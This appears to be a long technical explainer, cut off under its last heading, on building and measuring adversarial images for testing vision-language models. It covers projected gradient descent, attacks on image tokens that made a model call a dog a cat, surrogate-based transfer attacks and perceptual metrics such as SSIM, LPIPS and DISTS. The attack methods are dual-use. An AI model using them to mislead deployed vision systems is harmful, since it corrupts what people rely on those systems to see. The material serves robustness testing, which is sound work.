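# Adversarial test inputs limited by perceptual distance: how they are made, measured and used to test multimodal models

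## Test inputs that stay close to an original

A robustness test takes an input that a machine-learning model handles correctly, alters it in a way that should not affect the output, and checks whether the output changes. The original input is the seed and the alteration is the perturbation. If a tester chooses the perturbation to make the model err, the altered input is an adversarial example. To keep the altered input close to its seed, testers choose a distance measure, a function that quantifies how different two inputs are, and set an upper limit, written ε, on the distance. Researchers developed much of this method on image classifiers, which return one label from a fixed list, and later applied it to vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a text and return a decision or a text.

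In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered the pixels of a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps and gave the copy to Qwen3-VL, an open-weight VLM. They changed each colour value by at most 4 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest (1.6% of the range), so little that they left the altered photograph out of their figure. When asked what the picture showed, the model reported a tabby cat lying on the steps. Most attempts were less successful. Across 469 pairs of photographs with the same limit, the model named the new object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the old one was in 38.2% of cases.

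### The test written out

Write x for the seed image, t for the text that goes with it, M for the model and A(x, t) for the set of correct answers. Starting from a seed that the model answers correctly, the tester looks for an image x′ such that

- d(x, x′) ≤ ε (the copy is close to the seed),
- A(x′, t) = A(x, t) (the correct answer is the same),
- M(x′, t) ∉ A(x′, t) (the model's answer is wrong).

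The notation for answers follows *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), a method for testing VLMs. A is a set because several wordings can be right. In VQA v2, a standard collection of questions about photographs, an answer gets full credit if at least four of ten annotators gave it, but a synonym that none of them used can also be correct.

Definitions for classifiers tend to be shorter. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, require only that f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where f is the classifier and y the true label of the seed. They don't require x′ to have the same correct label as the seed, but assume that every input within ε does. If that assumption is false, a correct classification of x′ can be counted as an error.

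The model must get the seed right. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) points out that, without this requirement, an attacker could claim success by leaving a misclassified image unchanged.

### Right answer kept, model wrong, change unnoticed

Fazlija and colleagues separate three conditions that people often combine when they call an adversarial example "imperceptible", and each can fail while the others hold. First, the label that human annotators most often give must be the same for the original and altered images. Second, the model must give the altered image a label other than that one. Third, when people rate how modified images look, the average rating for altered images must be within a stated tolerance of the average for real ones.

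A change that people can see can still expose a model's error if it leaves the correct answer the same. Suppose the wall behind a dog in a photograph is changed from white to green. The wall still looks natural, and anyone comparing the two pictures will notice the difference, but the dog is still a dog, so a model that now calls it a cat is wrong. The same applies to noise. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning in VLMs, uses random noise that is clearly visible to a person but leaves the subject of the question identifiable.

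Whether an image edit is harmless depends on the question the VLM is asked. An edit that turns a wall green preserves the answer to "What animal is this?" but changes the answer to "What colour is the wall?". *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) gives the example of a 30-degree tilt, which should not affect whether there is an elephant in the room but could affect whether the ball on the left is blue. Testers therefore need to check that an edit is harmless for each question they pair it with.

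A small edit can also change the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. A model that still answers "3" looks robust but is wrong. They made 100 such edits for each of several size limits and had groups of people label the results, counting an edit as successful when more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 30% of the range from black to white, an automatic procedure succeeded in 21% of cases. At a limit of 40%, the automatic procedure succeeded in 37% of cases and edits made by hand succeeded in 88%.

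One of the models examined had a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change within the 40% limit could alter its correct answer. On the handmade edits within that limit, the model agreed with the human labellers 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but the model kept its original answer even when an edit had changed which digit people saw.

The 30% limit is about 19 times as wide as the 1.6% limit in the dog example, and the 40% limit is about 25 times as wide. A change of 1.6% is very unlikely to turn a dog into anything else, but I expect it is more likely to change the correct answer to a question about faint print or a slight difference in shade. The limit alone doesn't determine whether the correct answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a better distance measure can't entirely remove this difficulty. If a distance always placed images with the same correct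 label closer together than images with different labels, one could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the recognition task itself.

A person or an automated system therefore has to judge the correct answer separately, a procedure called the oracle. This matters for VLMs because an edit can change the correct answer, so a changed output is not necessarily a failure. Duan and colleagues collected 148,314 cases in which an edit to the image, the text or both moved a model's output away from the reference answers. An automated judge decided that the edit had changed the correct answer in 14.8% of them, even though filters had already removed the edits most likely to do that.

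A visible change can also make a good test, so imperceptibility is useful mainly as evidence that the change does not affect people's answers. If people cannot tell two pictures apart, they will give both the same answer to any question they settle by looking. The converse does not hold, because people can also give the same answer to pictures they can tell apart. The inference requires comparing the image with its seed, but "imperceptible" can also mean that an image does not look modified on its own. The ratings in *SCOOTER* use this second meaning, and the green wall could pass that test but fail a side-by-side comparison. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer "indistinguishable" because it makes the comparison explicit.

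### Three sets of permitted changes

A tester has to say in advance which altered images are allowed. Testers usually do this by limiting a pixel norm, a formula that turns the differences between corresponding pixel values into one number. The limit in the dog example uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The L0 norm counts changed pixels, so the change to the edited 3 measures 20. Pixel norms are easy to compute with, but they are a crude measure of how different two images look.

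Another choice is to allow every change that people cannot perceive. Laidlaw and colleagues write this as d\*(x, x′) ≤ ε\*, where d\* is the true perceptual distance, or how different the two images look to people, and ε\* is the distance at which a difference becomes visible. That threshold may vary from image to image. Nobody can compute d\* directly, so in practice a formula or a neural network is used to approximate it.

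The widest choice drops closeness and keeps only the correct label. An unrestricted adversarial example, in the sense that Laidlaw and colleagues use, is any image to which a classifier gives one label and people another. A bright sticker pasted into a corner of the picture qualifies. (The term is slippery: in *SCOOTER* an "unrestricted" example has no pixel norm to obey but must still look unmodified. Six published attacks of that kind failed the requirement when 346 people took part in the study.)

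Laidlaw and colleagues find that for small pixel limits these sets are nearly nested, with the pixel-limited set innermost. A pixel limit that is too generous admits images with a different correct label, as the edited digits show, and those images belong in neither of the other sets. Pixel limits also exclude many changes that people barely see. When Rosenfeld and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether there were two monarch butterflies in an image, it answered yes, but it answered no after they shifted the image two pixels to the left. Such a shift can change pixel values along every sharp edge by far more than 4 steps in 255, so a search under the limit used for the dog image would exclude it. The search would also exclude the wrinkle-like distortions in *When Surfaces Lie* (2026), where a VLM counted two animals instead of three after the image was distorted.

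Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who presented resistance to small perturbations as a security property why the perturbations had to be small. Real attackers seldom need to hide their changes. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match, for example, can try to get past an automatic copyright check by cropping the picture or filming it off a television, because the viewers do not mind. I think the objection is right about security but has much less force against measurement. A tester who wants to know how a model behaves near ordinary inputs sets a limit to avoid having a person check the correct answer for every altered image. The limit is useful for this as long as it does keep the correct answer the same.

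### How a VLM turns pixels into an answer

In most recent VLMs, the software first resizes the image and cuts it into small square patches. A vision encoder turns the patches into feature vectors. A projection layer converts these vectors into the same format as tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. The language model then processes the image and text tokens in one sequence and produces its answer token by token. In Qwen3-VL, each image token represents a fixed block of the picture, regardless of what the picture shows, and three further sets of image features go directly into the early layers of the language model. Older designs such as ViLT run image and text through a single network, which may output only whether a caption matches the image.

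Nearly all of this is differentiable, so a tester can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would shift the output. Resizing can interfere with this calculation, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the preprocessing of each model they tested in differentiable form. A tester can target either the final text or the image tokens before the language model receives them. The change from dog to cat targeted the image tokens. The perturbation moved each token of the dog photograph towards the token at the same position in a photograph of a cat.

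This kind of calculation needs white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and gradients. With black-box access, a tester can only submit inputs and look at outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Testers often get round this by computing the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they can access fully, and then trying it on the target. For VLMs the surrogate is typically CLIP, an encoder that places images and matching captions near each other, because testers assume the target contains a similar encoder. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks of this type usually work with limits of 8/255 to 16/255. Their own result at 4/255 is for a perturbation computed on the same model they tested, and it did not have to survive compression or work on other models.

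Some black-box tests involve no search. Rosenfeld and colleagues, for example, applied a fixed list of shifts, crops and tilts. On SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark, sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer at least once for 21% of images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a comparable 16–17% for the newer and smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, both under shifts and under padding or cropping. Both figures include answers that changed from wrong to right.

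### Projected gradient descent

When gradients are available, the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the version that most later work starts from. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. For a VLM that writes its answer as K tokens y₁ to y_K, the usual loss is

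L(x) = −(1/K) Σₖ log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x, t),

the average surprise of the model at each token of that answer. From a starting image x₀, usually a random point within the limit, the search repeats

xᵢ₊₁ = clip( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ)) ).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same step α. This is the best small step when the limit applies to each value separately, because moving one value less does not allow another to move more. Clipping then brings any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit, and keeps it within the range that an image file can hold. For example, if a value starts at 120, with ε = 4 and α = 1, four upward steps take it to 124. A fifth takes it to 125 and clipping returns it to 124, where it stays until the gradient changes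 sign.

The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of full size ε from the seed. The searches described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer will do. In a targeted search, the tester computes the loss on the desired wrong answer and takes steps that reduce the loss.

If PGD finds an error, the model has failed at that limit. Finding no error is much weaker evidence that the model is robust, because robustness is a claim about every image in the permitted set. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that PGD searches this set well. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses lay close together with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based methods would not do significantly better. But their evidence comes from small classifiers of digits and thumbnail photographs,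 and it concerns only how well PGD maximizes a given loss.

The success of an attack on a VLM depends heavily on the choice of loss. When Zhang and colleagues ran PGD with a loss on the output text, the rate of complete replacement of one object by another levelled off at around 24%, even as they raised the limit from 4/255 to 16/255. With their token-matching loss, the rate rose from 38.2% to 72% over the same range. I would therefore be cautious about treating a low success rate as evidence of robustness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that made Granite-Vision, a small VLM, report a military tank as an ambulance, but succeeded only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every limit tried. The paper calls Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but the low rate could also mean that the attack suits the model badly.

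Clipping is easy under a pixel limit because each colour value has its own limit. A perceptual distance depends on all the values together, so whether one pixel may change depends on the changes to the others. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the loop but measured distance with a neural network, and they had to approximate both the step and the return to the permitted set.

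## How the distance between two images is computed

A pixel limit compares two images one colour value at a time. Other distance measures compare small windows of the images, colours as people see them, or features that a neural network extracts. These measures can give very different distances for the same change.

A colour image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for vision encoders, holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A tester makes two altered copies. In the brighter copy, every value rises by 8/255. In the noisy copy, a separate coin toss for each value decides whether it rises or falls by 8/255. In this example, no value leaves the permitted range.

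### Pixel norms and PSNR

Let δᵢ be the change to the i-th colour value and N the number of values. The three common pixel norms are

- L∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value,
- L2 = √(Σ δᵢ²), the straight-line distance between the two images when each is a point in N-dimensional space,
- L0 = the number of pixels in which at least one value changed.

Every |δᵢ| is 8/255 in both copies, so both have L∞ = 0.031, L2 = 0.0314 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2 and L0 = 50,176, which is every pixel in the image. None of these distances depends on the signs or positions of the changes, so none can distinguish a uniform shift from noise.

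The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which engineers use to assess image compression, starts from the mean squared error, MSE = (1/N) Σ δᵢ². With values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE) decibels (dB),

so a higher PSNR means a closer copy. Both copies have a PSNR of 30.1 dB, and halving every change would add about 6 dB. For images of one size, PSNR carries the same information as L2, but it does not grow with the number of pixels. A 448×448 image brightened by the same amount would have the same PSNR and twice the L2. An L2 limit means little unless the tester also states the resolution.

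A limit on L∞ also restricts L2 and PSNR. If no value moves by more than 8/255, L2 cannot exceed 12.2 and PSNR cannot fall below 30.1 dB. Limits on L2 and PSNR do not restrict L∞ in the same way. Turning a black square of 7×7 pixels white changes 147 values by 1 each, which gives an L2 of √147 ≈ 12.1 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB, but L∞ is 1 and the white spot is easy to see.

*Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images* (2019) argues that L2 indicates the overall noise in an adversarial image better than L0 or L∞. L2 does reflect the total change, since it adds up every difference, but it ignores how the differences are arranged, which matters a great deal to a viewer. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives the well-known example of blurring, which strongly changes how a picture looks but produces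 only a small L2 distance from the original.

### Structural similarity

Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik, Hamid Sheikh and Eero Simoncelli published the structural similarity index (SSIM) in 2004 as a way to predict how good a degraded image looks next to its original. It compares small windows at the same position in the two images. For each window it uses the mean values μ and μ′, the variances σ² and σ′², and the covariance σₓₓ′, which is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places:

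SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)] · [(2σₓₓ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)].

The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern together. The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or nearly uniform. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they are normally C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. SSIM lies between −1 and 1, and identical windows score 1. The score for an image is the average over its windows. Testers who need a distance often use 1 − SSIM, although it does not satisfy the triangle inequality that a mathematical metric requires.

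In a flat patch of mid-grey, every value is 0.5. The brighter copy has a mean of 0.531 and a variance of zero. Its brightness fraction is 0.5315/0.5325 ≈ 0.998 and its pattern fraction is C₂/C₂ = 1, so SSIM is 0.998. The noisy copy has a mean of about 0.5 and a variance of (8/255)² ≈ 0.00098. Because the original patch doesn't vary, its covariance with the noisy copy is zero, and the pattern fraction is 0.0009/(0.00098 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.48.

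The result changes if the patch is strongly textured. Suppose it is a checkerboard of one-pixel squares alternating between 0.3 and 0.7, so its variance is 0.04. Because the noise is unrelated to the pattern, the covariance between the original and the noisy copy stays at about 0.04, and the variance of the copy rises only to about 0.041. The pattern fraction is then 0.0809/0.0819 ≈ 0.99.

| Change | L∞ | L2 | PSNR | SSIM on flat grey | SSIM on the checkerboard |
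|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value +8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 30.1 dB | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Random ±8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 30.1 dB | 0.48 | 0.99 |

SSIM penalizes noise less in busy parts of a picture than in smooth ones. This matches a property of human vision called masking. Grain that stands out against a clear sky is hard to see in gravel or foliage. A limit on SSIM therefore allows more noise in busy areas, while an L∞ limit allows the same amount everywhere.

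However, SSIM depends on exact alignment. If the checkerboard moves sideways by one pixel, light squares land on dark ones, the covariance becomes −0.04 and SSIM falls to −0.98, even though the pattern looks the same to a viewer. A two-pixel shift like the one that changed Qwen2.5-VL's answer about the butterflies can therefore lower SSIM sharply in textured areas, although few people would notice it.

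The SSIM score also depends on whether the software first converts the image to a single brightness channel, as many programs do. When the noise is independent in red, green and blue, the conversion cancels part of it, and the noisy grey patch scores about 0.67 instead of 0.48. An SSIM threshold is reproducible only if the tester states the colour conversion and the window size.

Multi-scale SSIM adds a rough allowance for viewing distance. It computes the fractions at full resolution, halves the resolution, computes them again, and continues through five scales. Writing pⱼ for the pattern fraction at scale j and b₅ for the brightness fraction at the coarsest scale,

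MS-SSIM = b₅^w₅ · p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ · p₃^w₃ · p₄^w₄ · p₅^w₅.

The usual weights w₁ to w₅ are 0.045, 0.286, 0.300, 0.236 and 0.133, so the finest detail counts least. Each halving of the resolution averages blocks of four pixels, which cuts the variance of random noise to a quarter. On the flat grey patch, the noisy copy's pattern fractions therefore rise from 0.48 at the finest scale to 0.79, 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. The combined score is about 0.88, compared with 0.48 for single-scale SSIM.

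### Colour difference

Equal steps in red, green and blue values do not look equally large. Colour scientists therefore convert colours to CIELAB, a coordinate system with one axis for lightness (L\*, from 0 to 100), one from green to red (a\*) and one from blue to yellow (b\*). The straight-line distance between two points in CIELAB is a reasonable estimate of how different the colours look. CIEDE2000 is a later formula that corrects some of its errors:

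ΔE₀₀ = √[ (ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC′/S_C) · (ΔH′/S_H) ].

Here ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are the differences in lightness, in chroma (how vivid a colour is) and in hue. The divisors scale these differences according to where the two colours lie in colour space. S_C is 1 + 0.045 times the average chroma of the two colours, so the same difference in chroma counts for less between two vivid reds than between two near-greys. R_T corrects an error that occurs mainly among blues. The full formula also has three constants for viewing conditions, normally set to 1.

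CIEDE2000 has a conventional scale, which pixel norms lack. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally cannot see a difference below 1, while differences between 1 and 2 are visible on close examination and those between 2 and 10 are visible at a glance. Above 10, the colours count as different. For the mid-grey patch, adding 8/255 raises L\* from 53.4 to 56.5 and gives a ΔE₀₀ of 3.0, which is in the range visible at a glance, although SSIM for the same change is 0.998. The two results are compatible because the scale applies to two plain areas of colour compared directly, while SSIM gives little weight to a small uniform change in brightness.

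In the noisy copy of the grey patch, the independent changes to red, green and blue create faintly coloured specks, and ΔE₀₀ averages about 7.7 per pixel. If the noise changed all three colours of each pixel together, the specks would be grey and every pixel would differ by about 3, as in the brighter copy. CIEDE2000 compares each pixel only with the matching pixel in the other image, so it cannot distinguish grey noise from a uniform shift. It also does not account for how the eye blends very fine specks at a normal viewing distance.

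An attack needs one number for the whole image. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) combine the per-pixel differences with an L2 norm in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*. A difference of 3.0 at each of 50,176 pixels gives a total of 672, so the scale from 1 to 10 does not apply to these totals.

They put this distance into the Carlini–Wagner attack, which normally looks for a small L2 change that causes an error, and compared the two versions at equal search budgets. Both caused an error on every image. At the largest budget reported for both, the colour-based version had a 76% larger L∞ and a 37% larger L2, but its total colour difference was 39% smaller. An attack can therefore change pixel values more while keeping the calculated difference in perceived colour smaller, by making changes where the formula gives them less weight. Only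 a test with viewers can establish whether people also find the results less noticeable.

*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses the plain CIELAB distance instead of CIEDE2000, because perturbations take more computation with CIEDE2000. This is because no choice of colour coordinates turns CIEDE2000 into an ordinary Lp distance (the family that includes L2).

### LPIPS

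Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which replaces the hand-written comparison with features from a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of perceptual distance based on LPIPS in their attacks. The LPIPS calculation has five steps.

1. Pass both images through the same image-recognition network, such as AlexNet or VGG, and keep the outputs of several layers. Each output is a grid of positions with a list of channel values at every position. A channel responds to some visual pattern, for example an edge at a certain angle.
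2. Divide the list at each position by its length, so that it becomes a vector of length 1.
3. Subtract the vector of one image from the vector of the other at the same position.
4. Multiply each channel's difference by a weight, square the results and add them up.
5. Average over all positions in a layer, then add the layers together.

In symbols, with ŷ and ŷ′ for the normalised features of the two images, H and W for the height and width of the grid in layer l, and w for the channel weights,

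d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ_positions ‖ wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ′ₗ) ‖².

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each channel by its own weight. Suppose a layer has one position and two channels, and the two images give (3, 4) and (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so scaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The difference is (−0.2, 0.2), and with both weights equal to 1 the distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second weight is 0, the distance is 0.04. Replacing (3, 4) with (6, 8) does not change the distance, because (6, 8) also scales to (0.6, 0.8). LPIPS therefore compares the relative strength of the channels at a position and ignores their overall strength.

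The weights come from human judgements. In each trial, a person saw a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original (a two-alternative forced choice). Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected these judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and people took about three seconds per choice. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, compression and warping, alone or in pairs, as well as the output of 96 small neural networks that reconstructed images imperfectly. The collection also includes choices between the outputs of real image-processing software, for a total of about 484,000 choices.

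To fit the weights, the team computed the distance from the original to each of the two versions. A small additional network used the two distances to predict which version people had chosen, and training adjusted the weights to improve the prediction. If the two judges of a training example disagreed, the target was one half. Weights could not go below zero, since a larger difference in some feature should never reduce the distance between two patches. In the AlexNet version, about half of the 1,152 weights ended up exactly zero, including 79.7% of those in the first layer but only 27.7% in the fifth.

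The researchers scored each measure by how often it agreed with individual judges on held-out examples. People often disagree with one another, so a typical person would score only 73.9%. L2 scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%, while LPIPS with a fixed network and fitted weights scored between 69.2% and 70.0%. Most of the gain over L2 came from the networks, which scored 67.0% to 68.9% without weights fitted to the judgements. A network with random parameters scored only 64.3%, so the earlier training on images mattered.

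Retraining the whole network on the judgements was less clearly beneficial. It improved agreement on the kinds of distortion in the training data, but on the outputs of real image-processing software the retrained AlexNet scored 64.3%, compared with 65.3% when only the weights were fitted. The retrained network had apparently overfitted to the training distortions.

LPIPS was designed to measure visible distortion. The study behind it used small patches to focus people on appearance rather than the meaning of the scene. In a second test, people saw an original and a distorted patch for one second each and said whether the two were the same. Measures that did well on the forced choices also tended to do well on this test, with a correlation of 0.93.

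The LPIPS weights, however, were fitted only to viewers' choices between two distorted patches. These choices show which patch looks closer to the original, but not the distance at which a difference becomes visible. An LPIPS value of 0.1 therefore has no fixed meaning, unlike a CIEDE2000 difference of 1, and the scale depends on which network LPIPS uses. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* uses the AlexNet version, while the comparisons published with DISTS use VGG. Testers who set a limit on LPIPS have to name the version and calibrate the limit with viewers.

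### DISTS

People rarely notice when one patch of grass replaces another patch of the same grass, but pixel norms, SSIM and LPIPS can all give a large distance for such a swap because individual blades no longer line up. *Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces deep image structure and texture similarity (DISTS), a measure designed to tolerate these swaps. In the paper's opening example, SSIM and LPIPS both score a heavily compressed picture of grass as better than a different crop of the same lawn, while people prefer the different crop.

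DISTS passes both images through a modified VGG network and keeps the feature maps of five layers. A feature map holds the values of one channel across the whole picture. The original red, green and blue values count as three more maps, which brings the total to 1,475. For each map, DISTS computes a texture term from the averages over the whole image and a structure term from the variances and the covariance:

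- texture: l = (2μμ′ + c₁) / (μ² + μ′² + c₁),
- structure: s = (2σₓₓ′ + c₂) / (σ² + σ′² + c₂).

The formulas have the same form as the two fractions in SSIM, but here they apply to entire feature maps. The distance is

D = 1 − Σ (α · l + β · s),

where every map has its own positive weights α and β, and all the weights together add up to 1. When the checkerboard moves by one pixel, the average of its raw values stays the same, so the texture term for that map is 1. The structure term is almost −1. The final distance depends on how much weight training has given to each term, and on the deeper maps.

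The averages capture much of how a texture looks. Ding and colleagues adjusted random images until all 1,475 averages matched those of a photograph of a texture. The results looked similar to the photograph, even though the averages do not constrain where individual details appear.

Training set the weights so that D came close to the human quality ratings in KADID-10k, which covers 81 photographs, each with 25 kinds of distortion at five strengths. At the same time, it reduced D between pairs of patches cut from the same texture image, using 5,640 such images. The human ratings kept the measure sensitive to blur and compression, and the texture pairs made it tolerant of resampling.

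Ding and colleagues asked ten people to rank 15 altered versions of each of ten textures by similarity to the original. The rank correlation with the human order, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.91 for DISTS, 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM. The study is small and tests exactly what DISTS was trained to do. On LIVE, a standard collection of ordinary distorted photographs, the three differed only slightly, at 0.954 for DISTS, 0.932 for LPIPS and 0.948 for SSIM.

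DISTS also changes little under small movements. When the originals in LIVE were shifted by 5%, rotated by 3 degrees or enlarged by 5%, its correlation with the quality ratings was still 0.93, while that of LPIPS fell to 0.78 and that of SSIM to 0.19. The researchers assumed, without collecting new ratings, that the old ones still applied, which is reasonable for such small changes.

Including the raw pixels ensures that D is zero only for identical images. Without them, two different images could in principle produce identical features and a distance of zero, because most networks discard information. Ding and colleagues prove that, with the pixels included, √D is a metric in the strict sense. To illustrate the difference, they started from pure noise and altered it to reduce each measure until it indicated a close match to a photograph. Reducing DISTS recovered the photograph, but reducing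 LPIPS left visible artefacts. An image can therefore have a low distance and still be visibly flawed, and an attacker can search for such images.

*Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) identifies comparison over the whole image as one of the main ways DISTS differs from SSIM. As a result, DISTS does not produce a map of where two images differ. Like LPIPS, it measures visible distortion, but its tolerance for changes in texture can be a problem in some VLM tests. For example, resampling a bed of pebbles could change the correct answer to a question about how many white pebbles lie near a shoe, though not to a question about what the ground is made of.

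### DreamSim

Two photographs of a dog in the same pose can look alike to people even when few pixels or local patterns match. LPIPS and DISTS were not built to measure this kind of similarity. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) call it mid-level similarity in *DreamSim* and place it between low-level properties such as texture and high-level ones such as an object's category. It includes similarity in layout, pose, perspective, and the number and shape of objects.

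To collect examples, the researchers generated sets of three pictures with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text. The pictures in each set came from the same prompt, such as a request for a certain kind of bird, but differed in details such as pose, colour or viewpoint. People chose which of two pictures was more similar to the third. The researchers started with 100,000 sets, ran ten rounds of judging and dropped a set as soon as anyone disagreed with the earlier votes. They kept 20,019 sets, with an average of seven unanimous votes each.

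DreamSim joins the feature vectors of three large vision models, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP), and measures the angle between the combined vectors of two pictures. Its training lightly adjusts the three models, changing parameters equivalent to about 0.67% of each model's size. If d_c is the distance to the picture that people chose and d_r the distance to the one they rejected, the loss for one set is

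max(0, 0.05 − (d_r − d_c)).

Training thus moves the chosen picture closer than the rejected one until the gap reaches 0.05. If the chosen picture is at a distance of 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.32, the gap is 0.02 and the loss is 0.03. Once the gap is 0.05 or more, the loss is zero and the set has no further effect. As with LPIPS, the model learns which of two images is closer, but training does not set a distance at which two images count as the same.

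Fu and colleagues report that DreamSim agrees with people 96.2% of the time on test sets, compared with 86.0% for DISTS, 70.7% for LPIPS, 57.3% for SSIM and 50% for random guessing. DreamSim's figure covers only cases where everyone agreed, which were left after filtering removed about 80% of the original sets. No measure could score as high on cases where people hesitate or disagree.

Experiments with altered images give some idea of what DreamSim responds to. Replacing the foreground with noise changed its choices more than replacing the background, and mirroring the reference picture had less effect than removing its colour. People may weigh these changes differently. Mirroring a picture can change the correct answer to a question about left and right, so DreamSim's tolerance of mirroring is a reason for caution when using it in tests of spatial questions.

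DreamSim measures shared content and layout, with some sensitivity to colour. A strict limit on DreamSim distance can reject an image whose subject has changed pose, while a looser one can accept an entirely new photograph of a similar scene. The looser limit is useful when a tester wants natural variation around a seed image, but passing it does not show that a viewer would fail to notice the change.

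### Cosine similarity of embeddings

Many testers skip the extra training and compare embeddings directly. An embedding is a single vector that a model produces for a whole image. For embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and the corresponding distance is 1 − cos(u, v). The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, whatever their lengths. With all weights equal to 1, LPIPS makes essentially the same comparison at each position of each layer and then averages. An embedding makes it once for the entire picture, so it can retain the subject of an image while losing the exact place of a detail.

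The result depends on how the model learned its embedding. CLIP learned from captions, so it tends to preserve what captions mention. DINO learned without captions, by giving similar outputs to different crops and alterations of the same image, and its embeddings retain more about the appearance and parts of objects. Neither was built to detect visible distortion. When Fu and colleagues tested them on the DreamSim sets without further training, the best version of DINO agreed with people 90.1% of the time and the best version of CLIP 83.1%. DISTS, a measure of distortion, did slightly better than CLIP on this test of layout and pose. A measure's purpose is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to how it will rank a given set of pictures.

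Training on the DreamSim sets, which record people's immediate impressions of how alike pictures are, usually improved agreement with the judgements of visible distortion behind LPIPS. But it reduced agreement with THINGS, a collection of judgements about which objects belong together as concepts.

### Choosing a limit when similarity depends on the question

A distance limit based on PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS or DISTS mainly restricts how much a copy may differ in appearance from one particular picture, while a limit based on DreamSim or an embedding restricts how much the subject and the arrangement may change. An image can meet either kind of limit and fail the other. For example, a new photograph of the same dog on the same steps may be close to the seed under CLIP but far from it under PSNR. Conversely, the pixels barely changed in the dog photograph that Qwen3-VL described as a cat, but a distance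 computed from the attacked encoder would probably be large.

People can judge the similarity of two images in more than one way. Zhang, Isola and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the answer depends on whether colour or shape matters. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) addresses this with a measure that takes two images and a text prompt naming the aspect to compare. People judged similarity separately for each aspect, and their judgements were used to train and test the measure. General VLMs given the same task still fell short of the human judgements. Such a measure could suit VLM tests, where the question determines which edits are harmless, but the tester would still have to choose the right aspect for every question.

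Combined tests change both the image and the text, and a multimodal embedding can measure both changes on one scale. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, compared 12 widely used embedding models with human judgements of similarity in meaning, gathered through a public website, and found only partial agreement. Multimodal models agreed with people best when comparing two images, less well when comparing an image with a text, and least when comparing two texts. A cosine threshold that approximates human judgement reasonably well for image changes can therefore do so poorly for text changes.

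## How well image distances agree with human observers

Researchers test how well a distance measure reflects what people see by asking viewers about images and comparing their answers with the computed distances. They use three main study designs, each with a different question for the viewer, and a measure can do well on one question and badly on another.

### Three questions for a viewer

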